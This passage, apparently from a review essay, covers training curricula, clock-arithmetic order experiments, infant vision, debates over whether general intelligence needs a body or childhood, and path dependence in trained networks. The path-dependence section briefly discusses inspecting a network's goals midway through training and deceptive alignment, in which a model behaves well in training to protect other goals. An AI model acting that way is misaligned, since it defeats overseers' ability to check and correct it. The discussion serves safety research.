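A curriculum can still improve one ability at the expense of another. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), an entry in the latest round, treated each line of text as separate for six passes through the data and then used whole documents for four. Compared with a similar model without the curriculum, it gained 8.5 points on a supplementary grammar test and lost a little on the main one. Comparing single models is risky because small models can differ by chance. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), a study of texts that mix languages, reduces this risk by training eight copies of each model. Its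 three-stage curriculum restarts the schedule for the size of the training steps at each stage, so its control uses ordinary text with the same restarts.

### Orders for larger models

Developers of large models already put their data in a rough order when they give the best sources a larger share in midtraining. But this changes which texts the model sees as well as when it sees them, so researchers can't tell from the finished model what the order contributed.

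Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models on the same texts in different orders. The models had 14 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens, cut into passages of 2,048 tokens. One version of each model received the passages in random order, and others received them sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of the verbs. For the largest size, they had the resources to test only the random and verb orders.

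The verb order improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average across models with up to 410 million parameters, but the 410-million-parameter model gained nothing. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by the age at which people learn words, which is the order most like childhood, had no consistent effect on grammar.

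Smaller models did benefit in another way. Elgaar and Amiri measured how much the slope of the loss varied from one batch of text to the next:

noise scale = total variance of the slopes ÷ squared size of the average slope

The noise scale is the variance divided by the square of the average slope's size, so a variance of 8 and an average slope of size 2 give 8/4 = 2. A larger value means that the direction in which to move the weights varies more from batch to batch. In models of up to 70 million parameters, random order tended to produce noisier slopes late in training. The small models' loss also got worse towards the end with random order, as the layer that predicts the next word ran short of capacity. The sorted orders avoided much of this, but the differences between orders shrank as the models grew.

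A shorter experiment would have missed the trouble late in training, because the orders looked similar up to 60 billion tokens. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 10 and 20 billion tokens, and its curricula mainly sped up the early and middle parts of training. Together, the two studies suggest that a curriculum can save some time and stabilize a small model, but they give little reason to expect it to make a large model more capable.

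These models also had nothing like a childhood. The lowest-scoring passages came first and often contained code and structured data, and the frequency order moved most of the ordinary web text to the end. Reversing the verb order removed much of its advantage, so the direction mattered. But this also reversed the order of the sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

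### A task that depended on order

Order had a far larger effect in an experiment in LeDoux's *The Order Is The Message* (2026). A small network learned to add two numbers, a and b, on a clock with 9,973 hours, where 9,000 + 2,000 is 1,027 because the count starts again after 9,973. LeDoux trained four versions of the network on the same 300,000 pairs of numbers, or 0.3% of the roughly 99 million possible pairs, and changed only the order of the examples.

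| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder when a is divided by 99, same order every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, repeated every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer, same order every pass | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

The network that saw its training examples in a new order on every pass, which is the usual method, memorized them but hardly learned to add. Random guessing would be correct 0.01% of the time.

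Order can matter because each training step changes the point from which the next one starts. If a network learns from batch A and then batch B, the slope it follows for B is approximately

slope of B − (step size × curvature of B × slope of A)

where both slopes are those at the starting point and curvature is how fast B's slope changes as the weights move. Take a network with a single weight, w, that starts at 0. Let A's slope be w − 1, B's slope be 2(w + 1) and the step size be 0.1. Learning from A moves the weight to 0.1. B's slope there is 2.2 instead of 2, and the weight ends at −0.12. If B comes first, the weight moves to −0.2 and then to −0.08. The same two lessons have led to different places.

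If the order changes on every pass, these small differences push the network in different directions and mostly cancel. After 400 passes, random pushes of equal size add up to about 20 times a single push, while pushes in the same direction add up to 400 times. Repeating one order can therefore have a large cumulative effect, helpful or harmful. When LeDoux sorted the examples by answer, each batch contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers, so the network kept adjusting to those answers just before the next batch brought different ones.

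The task explains why the other two repeated orders helped. A network can add on a clock by placing the numbers around circles, so that adding a number means rotating by an angle. It can use many circles, which differ in how many times the numbers from 0 to 9,972 go round. In the order based on 99, neighbouring examples usually have the same a or values of a that are 99 apart. On a circle that the numbers go round 101 times, two numbers 99 apart are less than one degree apart. The network came to use this circle in all six runs of this order, although no single example indicates the number 101. A repeated random order also favors some circles over others, and any circle can be useful for this task.

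These two networks reached the same accuracy with different internal solutions, so order affected more than speed. But language may have no equivalent of the circles, and LeDoux accepts that repeating an order alone might not help with other tasks. The effect also built up over hundreds of passes, whereas large language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times. Because the sorted order put similar numbers in the same batch, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the batches' sequence from the effect of their contents.

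Even in clock arithmetic, order mattered much less when the network had enough data. LeDoux repeated the experiment with a 97-hour clock, training the network on about a quarter of all the pairs, and it learned to add whether or not the order was repeated. Under the standard settings, it needed 230 passes through the data with a repeated random order and 253 with a changing one. When LeDoux weakened the penalty on large weights, which is there to discourage memorizing, it needed 1,206 and 1,776. None of the successful orders went from easy to hard, so the experiment supports the idea that order can matter, but not the usual kind of curriculum.

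### Blurred sight as a curriculum

A baby's improving eyesight gives it one easy-to-hard schedule without a teacher. Kravchenko (2024), in *Endogenous and Exogenous Factors Shaping Visual Development in Early Infancy*, puts a newborn's eyesight at about 20/400, so the baby must be 20 feet away to see detail that an adult with normal sight can see from 400 feet. By three or four months, it is about 20/40. The light-sensitive cells at the centre of a newborn's eye are wide and sparse, and its visual cortex still has few connections. Colour vision is also weak at first.

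In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues, including Richard Held of the kitten carousel experiment, proposed that newborns' blurry vision is useful. They drew on studies of children born with dense cataracts that were removed later. After surgery these children see more sharply than a newborn, but some have lasting trouble with tasks such as recognizing faces, which require combining information from across an image. The researchers suggested that the children had missed the stage in which blur hides fine detail and forces the brain to use large patterns.

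The children had also gone without normal sight for months or years, which could explain their difficulties even if early blur has no benefit. So the researchers tested the idea by training networks to recognize faces. Networks that saw blurred pictures before sharp ones combined information over larger areas and recognized faces across a wider range of blur. This supports the proposed mechanism, at least in networks, but it can't show that missing early blur caused the children's problems.

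Later work has made the schedule more realistic. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) collected measurements of people's visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25, and fitted a smooth curve to each. It then adjusted the training pictures to follow these curves as training progressed. In a run of 300 passes through the pictures, for example, each pass would represent one month of life. The networks relied more on shape and coped better with distorted pictures.

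Researchers usually measure reliance on shape with pictures that give conflicting clues, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that answers "cat" 60 times, "elephant" 20 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 60/80, or 75%. Ordinary image networks tend to answer "elephant", while people nearly always answer "cat". Blur removes the wrinkles in the skin but leaves much of the outline, so a network that starts its training on blurred pictures has to use the outline.

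But blurred pictures may help whenever they come. To show that the order matters, an experiment has to compare the developmental schedule with the same blurred and sharp pictures in random order. Duration also matters, because a learner whose sight never clears can suffer lasting harm. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) argues that both effects are real, and that early blur may be useful if sharp sight follows. Researchers could use MIMo to extend these tests to a learner that moves.

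Even if blur does help, a designer could copy it without giving the system a body or a childhood, since blurring photographs takes a few lines of code.

### Stages without a teacher

Learners can go through stages even when their training isn't divided into stages. Rohde and Plaut's networks learned short-range patterns first, although they saw the full language from the beginning. Wu and colleagues found that different image networks learn examples in much the same order when the data is shuffled.

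One ability can appear long before another even when a network trains on both from the first step. In the simplest networks, each training step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error about a pattern, and the fraction is larger for patterns that are common or pronounced. Suppose each step removes 10% of the error about a strong pattern and 1% of the error about a weak one. After 20 steps, 12% of the error about the strong pattern remains (0.9²⁰), compared with 82% for the weak one (0.99²⁰). The weak pattern needs about 200 steps to reach the same level.

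Language models also show less regular stages. In the 2025 BabyLM round, Charpentier and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training. Grammar scores rose throughout, but scores on a test of past tenses for made-up verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then rose. Some models tracked which objects were in which box well at first, got worse and then improved again. Children follow a similar U-shaped course with irregular verbs.

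To look for stages inside the networks, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at intervals during training and used a statistical model to sort these snapshots into five phases. Their smallest networks went through the same sequence of phases whether the text came in random or sorted order, and the curricula mainly changed how long each phase lasted. The researchers had chosen the number of phases in advance and used the same set for all the networks, so this method could miss finer differences.

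These results weaken the argument that machines should learn in stages because children do. A child's stages could come from a schedule that matters, or they could simply be how gradual learning appears to an observer. The results also help explain why sorting data often fails to help, since a network that already learns simple patterns first gains little from being shown them first. Aw and colleagues trained a network on one child's video in order of age and found no clear benefit from that order.

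The argument for staging is stronger when an early ability changes what the learner can experience next. A baby that learns to crawl can reach a cupboard, and a child that learns to read can learn from books. Shuffling a fixed collection of text or video can't test this, because everything in the collection is available from the start. A fair test would compare a learner whose progress determines what it can experience with one that has access to everything at once.

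## Whether general intelligence needs a body or a childhood

Experiments with kittens, robots and curricula test how a body or an ordered upbringing affects the learning of particular skills. The necessity claim is much stronger, because it rules out every other route to general intelligence, however much data a system gets. The case for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Every agent that everyone agrees is generally intelligent has a body and grew up using it.
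2. Growing up in a body gives these agents something that general intelligence depends on.
3. Nothing else, such as text or video, can provide it.
4. So no system will become generally intelligent without growing up in a body.

### The argument from known minds

*NeuroAI and Beyond* starts by noting that all the agreed examples of intelligence are embodied. It adds that evolution links them, since the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees leads gradually to our own. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, make the same observation and cite Held and Hein's kitten experiment, although other laboratories had trouble repeating its result.

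But the agreed examples also have many other features in common. They all consist of cells, need food and descend from other animals, and few people think a machine must do the same. We can't tell from the pattern alone which of the shared features matter.

Agreement is also an odd test to use here. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) argues that current language models are already generally intelligent. Anyone who thinks a body is essential will reject that example, so as long as their agreement is required, the list of agreed examples will include only embodied ones, whatever machines learn to do.

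*NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests a broad definition of intelligence, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. This definition almost requires a body, since anything that reproduces has one. The paper also distinguishes "actual" general intelligence from the "simulated" kind, which language models may already show, according to the workshop report. If a system could pass every test and still only simulate general intelligence, nothing it did could count against the claim that general intelligence needs a body.

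Copying raises a separate problem for the claim that general intelligence needs a childhood. Stefik and Price plan to copy what one robot has learned into others. If the original were generally intelligent, the copies would be too as soon as they were switched on, though only the original would have had a childhood. A mind's abilities depend on its current state, and a childhood is one way to produce that state. The claim that a childhood is necessary therefore has to be a prediction that engineers will find no other workable way to produce it, and evidence can count for or against that prediction.

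### What text leaves out

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) accept that many human-level abilities don't require a body, but argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, cannot emerge without one. One of their reasons is that good plans depend on physical details. To plan a route through a building, a robot must know whether it will fit under the beams and whether the floor will hold its weight. Another is that a sentence gives only one interpretation of a scene. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" omits that the meat must be cooked and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection, and nobody could list all the exceptions.

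These are good reasons to expect gaps in a system that has only read text, but weaker reasons to think that only a body could fill them. A camera and a set of building plans would also show the height of the beams. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so even they don't insist on a physical body.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, has made the best-known case against language models in 2026. In April he told an audience that they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). He argued that they lack a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a world model can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions and choosing the best. LeCun thought that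 almost no current AI agents could predict the effects of their actions. He expected that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

In July LeCun argued that language models are useless on raw signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*). But this is an argument for different data and a different training objective, not for a body. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he said at the same event that watching the world teaches a child more about it than all the text on the internet teaches any chatbot. A machine can watch without having limbs. Tan and Jaiswal themselves point out that LeCun's earlier papers on world models barely mention embodiment as a requirement.

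LeCun does give action a role in his paper with Dupoux and colleagues. They argue that a system that only observes can't decide what data to get next and struggles to tell causes from correlations. A system that learns only by acting needs a huge number of attempts even for simple tasks, and it can't try everything in a real body with 200 or more ways to move. They therefore want each kind of learning to help the other. They also argue that no training set can prepare a system for everything, because the world keeps changing and new cases arise. That is a good argument for machines that keep learning throughout their working lives, but it has little bearing on how they should start.

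### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, designs the games to require only core knowledge, so that knowing a lot of facts is little help. People can solve all of the games, but the score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

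In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, and it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter has it summarized, a step called compaction.

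OpenAI had shown in July why this matters, using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". Constantin also notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is the fair comparison with Sol and still shows a very large improvement in the model itself.

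But the headline goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games. It supplies memory, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, similarly rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

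As it played, Astra wrote logical rules for how each game worked, in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. These rules serve as a world model in LeCun's sense, since they predict what an action will do. Even Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, accepts this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system impressive, but he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

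ARC Prize is also cautious and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The model also receives each frame as a grid written out in text, so it doesn't have to pick out objects in a picture as *BabyVision* requires. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that it can reason with core knowledge, but no evidence that it sees as a child does.

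The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817. The expense matters because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Mathematics provides a more striking example. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Claude had guidance from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved another longstanding problem, the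 cycle double cover conjecture. Paolo and colleagues draw on a school of thought that holds that reason grows out of bodily experience, but if that is right, the reasoner evidently doesn't need bodily experience of its own.

### Other people's experience

Supporters of embodiment can reply that Claude and Astra learned from text written by people with bodies. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of asking whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. They say any explanation must eventually rest on the fact that other people have eaten bananas of that colour and been fine. A language model that answers correctly is relying on those people's bodily experience.

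The reply that an artificial system borrows its knowledge from people with bodies supports only the weaker claim that somebody had to have a body. Nearly everyone who knows which mushrooms are deadly also learned it from others, often through a book, and we don't think them less intelligent for it. The lever and bell example led to the same conclusion, since a baby could learn how the toy worked by watching its sister. The necessity claim is about the system's own development, so anyone who gives this reply has given up that claim.

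The reply is more useful for predicting where such systems will fail. Text contains only what people have bothered to write down. Mathematicians write out their arguments in full, but few people have described how tightly to hold a wet glass. A system that learned mainly from text should therefore be strong at mathematics and programming and weak at handling objects, which is roughly what we see.

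It should also do badly where there is no experience to inherit. The ARC games partly test this, because the rules of each game are new to the player. Astra had to get the relevant experience itself, which it did by pressing buttons and seeing what happened. This supports the view that acting matters, though Astra needed no body beyond a few game controls.

### Robots in strangers' homes

If general intelligence includes physical skill, mathematical ability alone is not enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) recalls a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In September 2026 the American company Figure ran a similar test with other chores. Its humanoid robot, controlled by a network called Helix 2.5, went into 30 homes around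 San Francisco where Figure had collected no data, to tidy the living room, fold towels and make the bed.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes a test in which the robot had to tidy a room by putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left any part of the task undone or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 attempts.

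A robot can have a low success rate on whole tasks even if it succeeds at most steps. If it picked up each toy successfully 96% of the time, it would clear 14 toys only about 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). A household wants many tasks done every day, so a home robot would need to be much more reliable than that. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* says it would also have to be safe around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances, and Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

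The most important part of the test for the necessity claim is Figure's comparison with a network that had no pretraining. Figure trained this second network with the same design and the same examples of the three tasks, and it succeeded in only 9% of trials. The pretraining used Index, a collection of videos that people record with a phone app or a wearable camera as they go about their daily lives. Helix 2.5 started from random weights, whereas its predecessor started from a model already trained on language and images.

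So most of the robot's success in new homes came from recordings of people's movements. The robot didn't play, explore out of curiosity or pass through developmental stages. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, so roughly every 25 minutes it adds as much video as the whole BabyView dataset contains. One day's recordings would fill nearly 14 years of ten-hour waking days. A child learns to fold a towel far more efficiently, but that doesn't show that a robot has to learn the way a child does. The result supports LeCun's view that physical skill requires data other than text.

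Another American company, Physical Intelligence, instead built its π0.7 model, from April 2026, on one of Google's language models and added a smaller network to produce the movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a two-armed industrial robot running the model folded T-shirts with 80% success, although nobody had collected any folding data on that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try at folding shirts with the same robot by remote control. A skill learned with some bodies can apparently transfer to another, which would be surprising if each body needed its own childhood.

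The same model also shows how much help robots still need. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time by itself and 95% when a person guided it through the steps (Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026)). It also couldn't make toast from a single command. It's unclear how new the air fryer task was, because the training data included two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and others in which a robot arm opened one and put a bottle inside. The company admits that with so much data it can hardly tell which tasks are new.

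By the autumn, robots still needed preparation for each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own data to fine-tune a model for their application. The robot maker 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot whose owners can book a human expert to supervise it remotely during difficult chores (Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A ten-year-old needs neither kind of help, so LeCun's low opinion of machines in the physical world still has a good deal of support.

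### Minds with little use of a body

Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, give three examples against the argument that general intelligence needs a body. People would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us only by radio, and a brain kept alive in a vat too. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

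These examples show that a mind can manage with very little movement once it has developed, but not how it could develop. Hawking had an ordinary childhood and became ill as a young adult, the brain in the vat presumably developed in a body before it was removed, and we don't know how the alien grew up.

People with severe impairments from birth are a better test. Christy Brown, an Irish writer and painter born in 1932, had cerebral palsy and could control little except his left foot. In his memoir he recalled taking chalk from his sister with that foot when he was five. His mother then taught him the alphabet, and he later wrote novels. Brown missed most of the reaching, grasping and crawling that developmental roboticists regard as the foundation of later abilities. He could still see, hear, feel and move his eyes, and he had a large family who talked to him.

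Blind children's grasp of space and Helen Keller's education support the same conclusion, although Keller could see and hear for her first 19 months. People can evidently do without any one of several channels, but none of these people lacked all of them. These cases are therefore strong evidence that intelligence doesn't need a *typical* body, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need a body at all.

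The lives of Brown and Keller are also better evidence about bodies than about childhoods. Both depended on years of patient teaching, which fits the idea that a mind needs an upbringing. Both also inherited human brains, which evolved in ancestors who moved around. A supporter of embodiment could therefore say that a child who can't move still relies on its ancestors' bodies. But if one learner can rely on other bodies through its genes, it is hard to see why another could not do so through text and video.

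An agent whose only body is a computer is the reverse of Brown's case, since it can do a lot but feels nothing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only what was on the screen. The model also beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends. It controlled what it saw next and could test the effects of its actions, which are two of the things people value in a body.

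Whether that counts as embodiment depends on the definition. Paolo and colleagues include anything that perceives, interacts with and learns from its environment, and so adapts to it, such as a smart router that learns to direct traffic in a telecommunications network. They also expect future personal assistants to be embodied agents in a "symbolic realm". The narrower definition in *NeuroAI and Beyond* excludes the router and other software agents, probably including Sol.

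The claim that general intelligence needs embodiment may well be true if embodiment is defined broadly, but then it requires little more than an agent that can act and learn from the results, which software developers are already building. Under the narrow definition, it is a bold claim about bodies, and most of the arguments for it don't support it because they are about feedback and causes. Will Conner, a reader who commented on the Daily Nous article, raised a related objection, that those who insist on embodiment care about adaptive response to an environment, which Chen and colleagues' examples don't address.

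### Which definition each side needs

People also disagree about what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two criteria. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything humans can do, or only what is important. Whether physical tasks count matters most for the necessity claim.

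| Source | What general intelligence means | Does physical skill count? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do | Only if controlling a body is a cognitive task |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Yes, if "any skill" means what it says |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Learning and reasoning at or above human level across diverse tasks and environments | Yes, in their view |
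| *NeuroAI and Beyond* | Adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce | Yes, almost by definition |

Chen and colleagues need a definition that leaves out physical skill, but Daniel Story, another Daily Nous reader, objected that theirs doesn't quite do this. People use their brains to control their movements, he argued, so motor control seems to be a cognitive ability, and a radio alien without it would not meet the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, as it must if the definition is to include Hawking.

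Their case has become stronger since February, if physical skill is set aside. They ranked the evidence in three tiers, according to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation and the next is expert work such as solving olympiad problems, and they thought models had reached both. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good candidate for one. If general intelligence means this breadth and depth of thinking, the claim that it needs a body or a childhood is probably already false.

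Supporters of the claim need a definition that includes physical skill. This is reasonable, since a person who could prove theorems but never learn to use an unfamiliar kitchen would lack something that nearly everyone has. But such a definition requires a body only for doing the tasks, so a robot that got its body on the last day of training could still satisfy it. Tan and Jaiswal's most demanding test has the same limitation. They say that most discerning researchers will be convinced only when a robot has coped with live, uncontrolled situations in the real world for a long time, but a robot could do that whatever its history.

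Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea that humans have general intelligence. They argue that evolution specialized people for survival in the physical world, and that we overlook the countless tasks we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is often called the greatest chess player in history, but he is much weaker than an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. If they are right, humans and animals are examples of specialized intelligence, and the argument from known minds shows at most that a body helps produce the human kind.

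No machine yet combines research-level mathematics with a ten-year-old's competence in a kitchen, so on the wider definition nothing has refuted the necessity claim. A robot might refute it by passing Tan and Jaiswal's test after pretraining mainly on recordings of other people, without months of play or any staged upbringing. A childhood would then be optional even for physical skill. Helix 2.5 is a long way from that, at 56% on three chores in Figure's comparison, but it improved from 9% through this kind of pretraining.

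## Path dependence in trained networks

The shaping claim, that early training determines much of what a system ends up with, could be true even if neither a body nor a childhood is necessary. Whether it is plausible depends on how much a trained network usually retains from earlier in its training.

Machine learning researchers discuss this under the name of path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. Their post breaks the idea down into eight questions:

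1. Variance across runs: do networks end up different if only the random seed differs? The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, usually the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Sensitivity to the setup: would two laboratories using roughly the same recipe get different models?
3. Distinct clusters: do the finished models fall into a few separate types, or do they vary continuously?
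4. Stability of clusters: does a network that joins one type early on stay in it?
5. Predictive power: can an engineer tell from a half-trained network how it will turn out?
6. Sensitivity to early interventions: does a small early change, such as a few special examples, still have an effect at the end?
7. Survival of circuits: do the circuits that form early, meaning groups of connections that do one job together, remain in the finished network?
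8. A closed-form bias: can a researcher tell which of two solutions training will reach by comparing the solutions, for example by counting their parts, without following the order in which the network learns things?

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the answers tend to be correlated, but they say they have no proof. Exceptions are easy to imagine. Every run might discard its early circuits and produce similar models in the end, so a check halfway through would predict little. Or a random event late in training might make runs differ even though nothing early had any influence. The answers may also depend on the kind of training, as Robert Kirk pointed out in a comment on the post. Hubinger agreed and added that developers could treat the degree of path dependence as a design choice.

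### Checking a system halfway

Suppose engineers have a method for reading a network's goals that works only while the network is fairly simple. They use it halfway through training and find nothing wrong. If path dependence is high, the goals will probably stay the same as the network becomes more capable, so the early result is still evidence about the finished system. If path dependence is low, later training may replace the circuits they inspected, and the result may be out of date.

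A correction made midway through training may not last. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that extra training on difficult cases might add only a shallow patch that later training removes, even if the rest of the network is stable. A correction lasts only if later training builds on what it changed or leaves it alone.

High path dependence also has drawbacks. A laboratory that copied another's training recipe with small differences might get a model with different values, so one success would be weaker evidence about the next attempt. With low path dependence, developers could expect similar recipes to give similar results, including bad ones. Arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect other goals, often depend on how path-dependent training is.

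### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how history can persist. It predicts the cost of posting a parcel from two features, its weight x₁ and its size x₂, both measured as differences from the average:

prediction = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The true cost is x₁, so size is irrelevant. The loss is half the average squared error, and each feature that varies has an average square of 1. Both weights start at zero.

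In the first history, all the early parcels have average size, so x₂ is always 0 and only x₁ varies. The slope of the loss is w₁ − 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so training ends at (1, 0). After that, heavy parcels are always large and light ones always small, so x₁ = x₂. Both slopes are now w₁ + w₂ − 1, which is already zero at (1, 0), so the weights stay there.

In the second history, the two features agree from the beginning. The slopes are equal at every step, so the model's two weights rise together until they add up to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). Both models are perfect on parcels whose weight and size agree, but they give different outputs for other parcels.

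| Weight and size (x₁, x₂) | True cost | Model (1, 0) | Model (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2, −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One small, heavy parcel, like the one in the last row, is enough to distinguish the models, but no test on parcels like those in the last phase of training could do so.

The example also shows that Hebbar and Hubinger's questions can have different answers. Shuffling the parcels within each phase doesn't affect where training ends, so runs with different seeds would agree, but reordering the phases does. If the features agree first and x₁ varies alone afterwards, training goes to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (1, 0.5), which no longer fits the first parcels. If the engineer mixes both kinds of parcel throughout, training ends at (1, 0) from any starting point, because only those weights fit all the parcels. History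 matters here because the later data don't determine both weights and the earlier data are no longer used in training.

### How a penalty erases history

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss. With a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²), the two slopes become

w₁ + w₂ − 1 + λw₁ and w₁ + w₂ − 1 + λw₂

Subtracting one from the other leaves λ(w₁ − w₂), so each step multiplies the difference between the weights by 1 − (step size × λ), whatever the parcels are. The difference never changes if there is no penalty, because λ is then zero, but with a penalty it shrinks roughly as e^(−λt), where t is the sum of the step sizes so far.

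If λ is 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, each step removes a thousandth of the difference. Starting from (1, 0), the model changes like this while the features continue to agree:

| Steps | Weights | Prediction for a small, heavy parcel (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 693 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,386 | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 4,600 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.01 |

An error in the sum of the weights would shrink by a fifth at every step, so the model learns the task hundreds of times faster than it loses the effects of its history. An engineer who watched only the loss would see almost no change over those 4,600 steps. The penalty pushes the model toward splitting the total evenly between the two weights, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². In this case forgetting also does harm, because the model had learned the right rule from its first history.

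Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained image classifiers from random starting weights of different overall sizes. With small steps and no penalty, all the networks classified more than 99.5% of their training pictures correctly, but accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. Larger steps with a strong penalty reduced the gap to 0.3 percentage points, and a standard, well-tuned recipe removed it.

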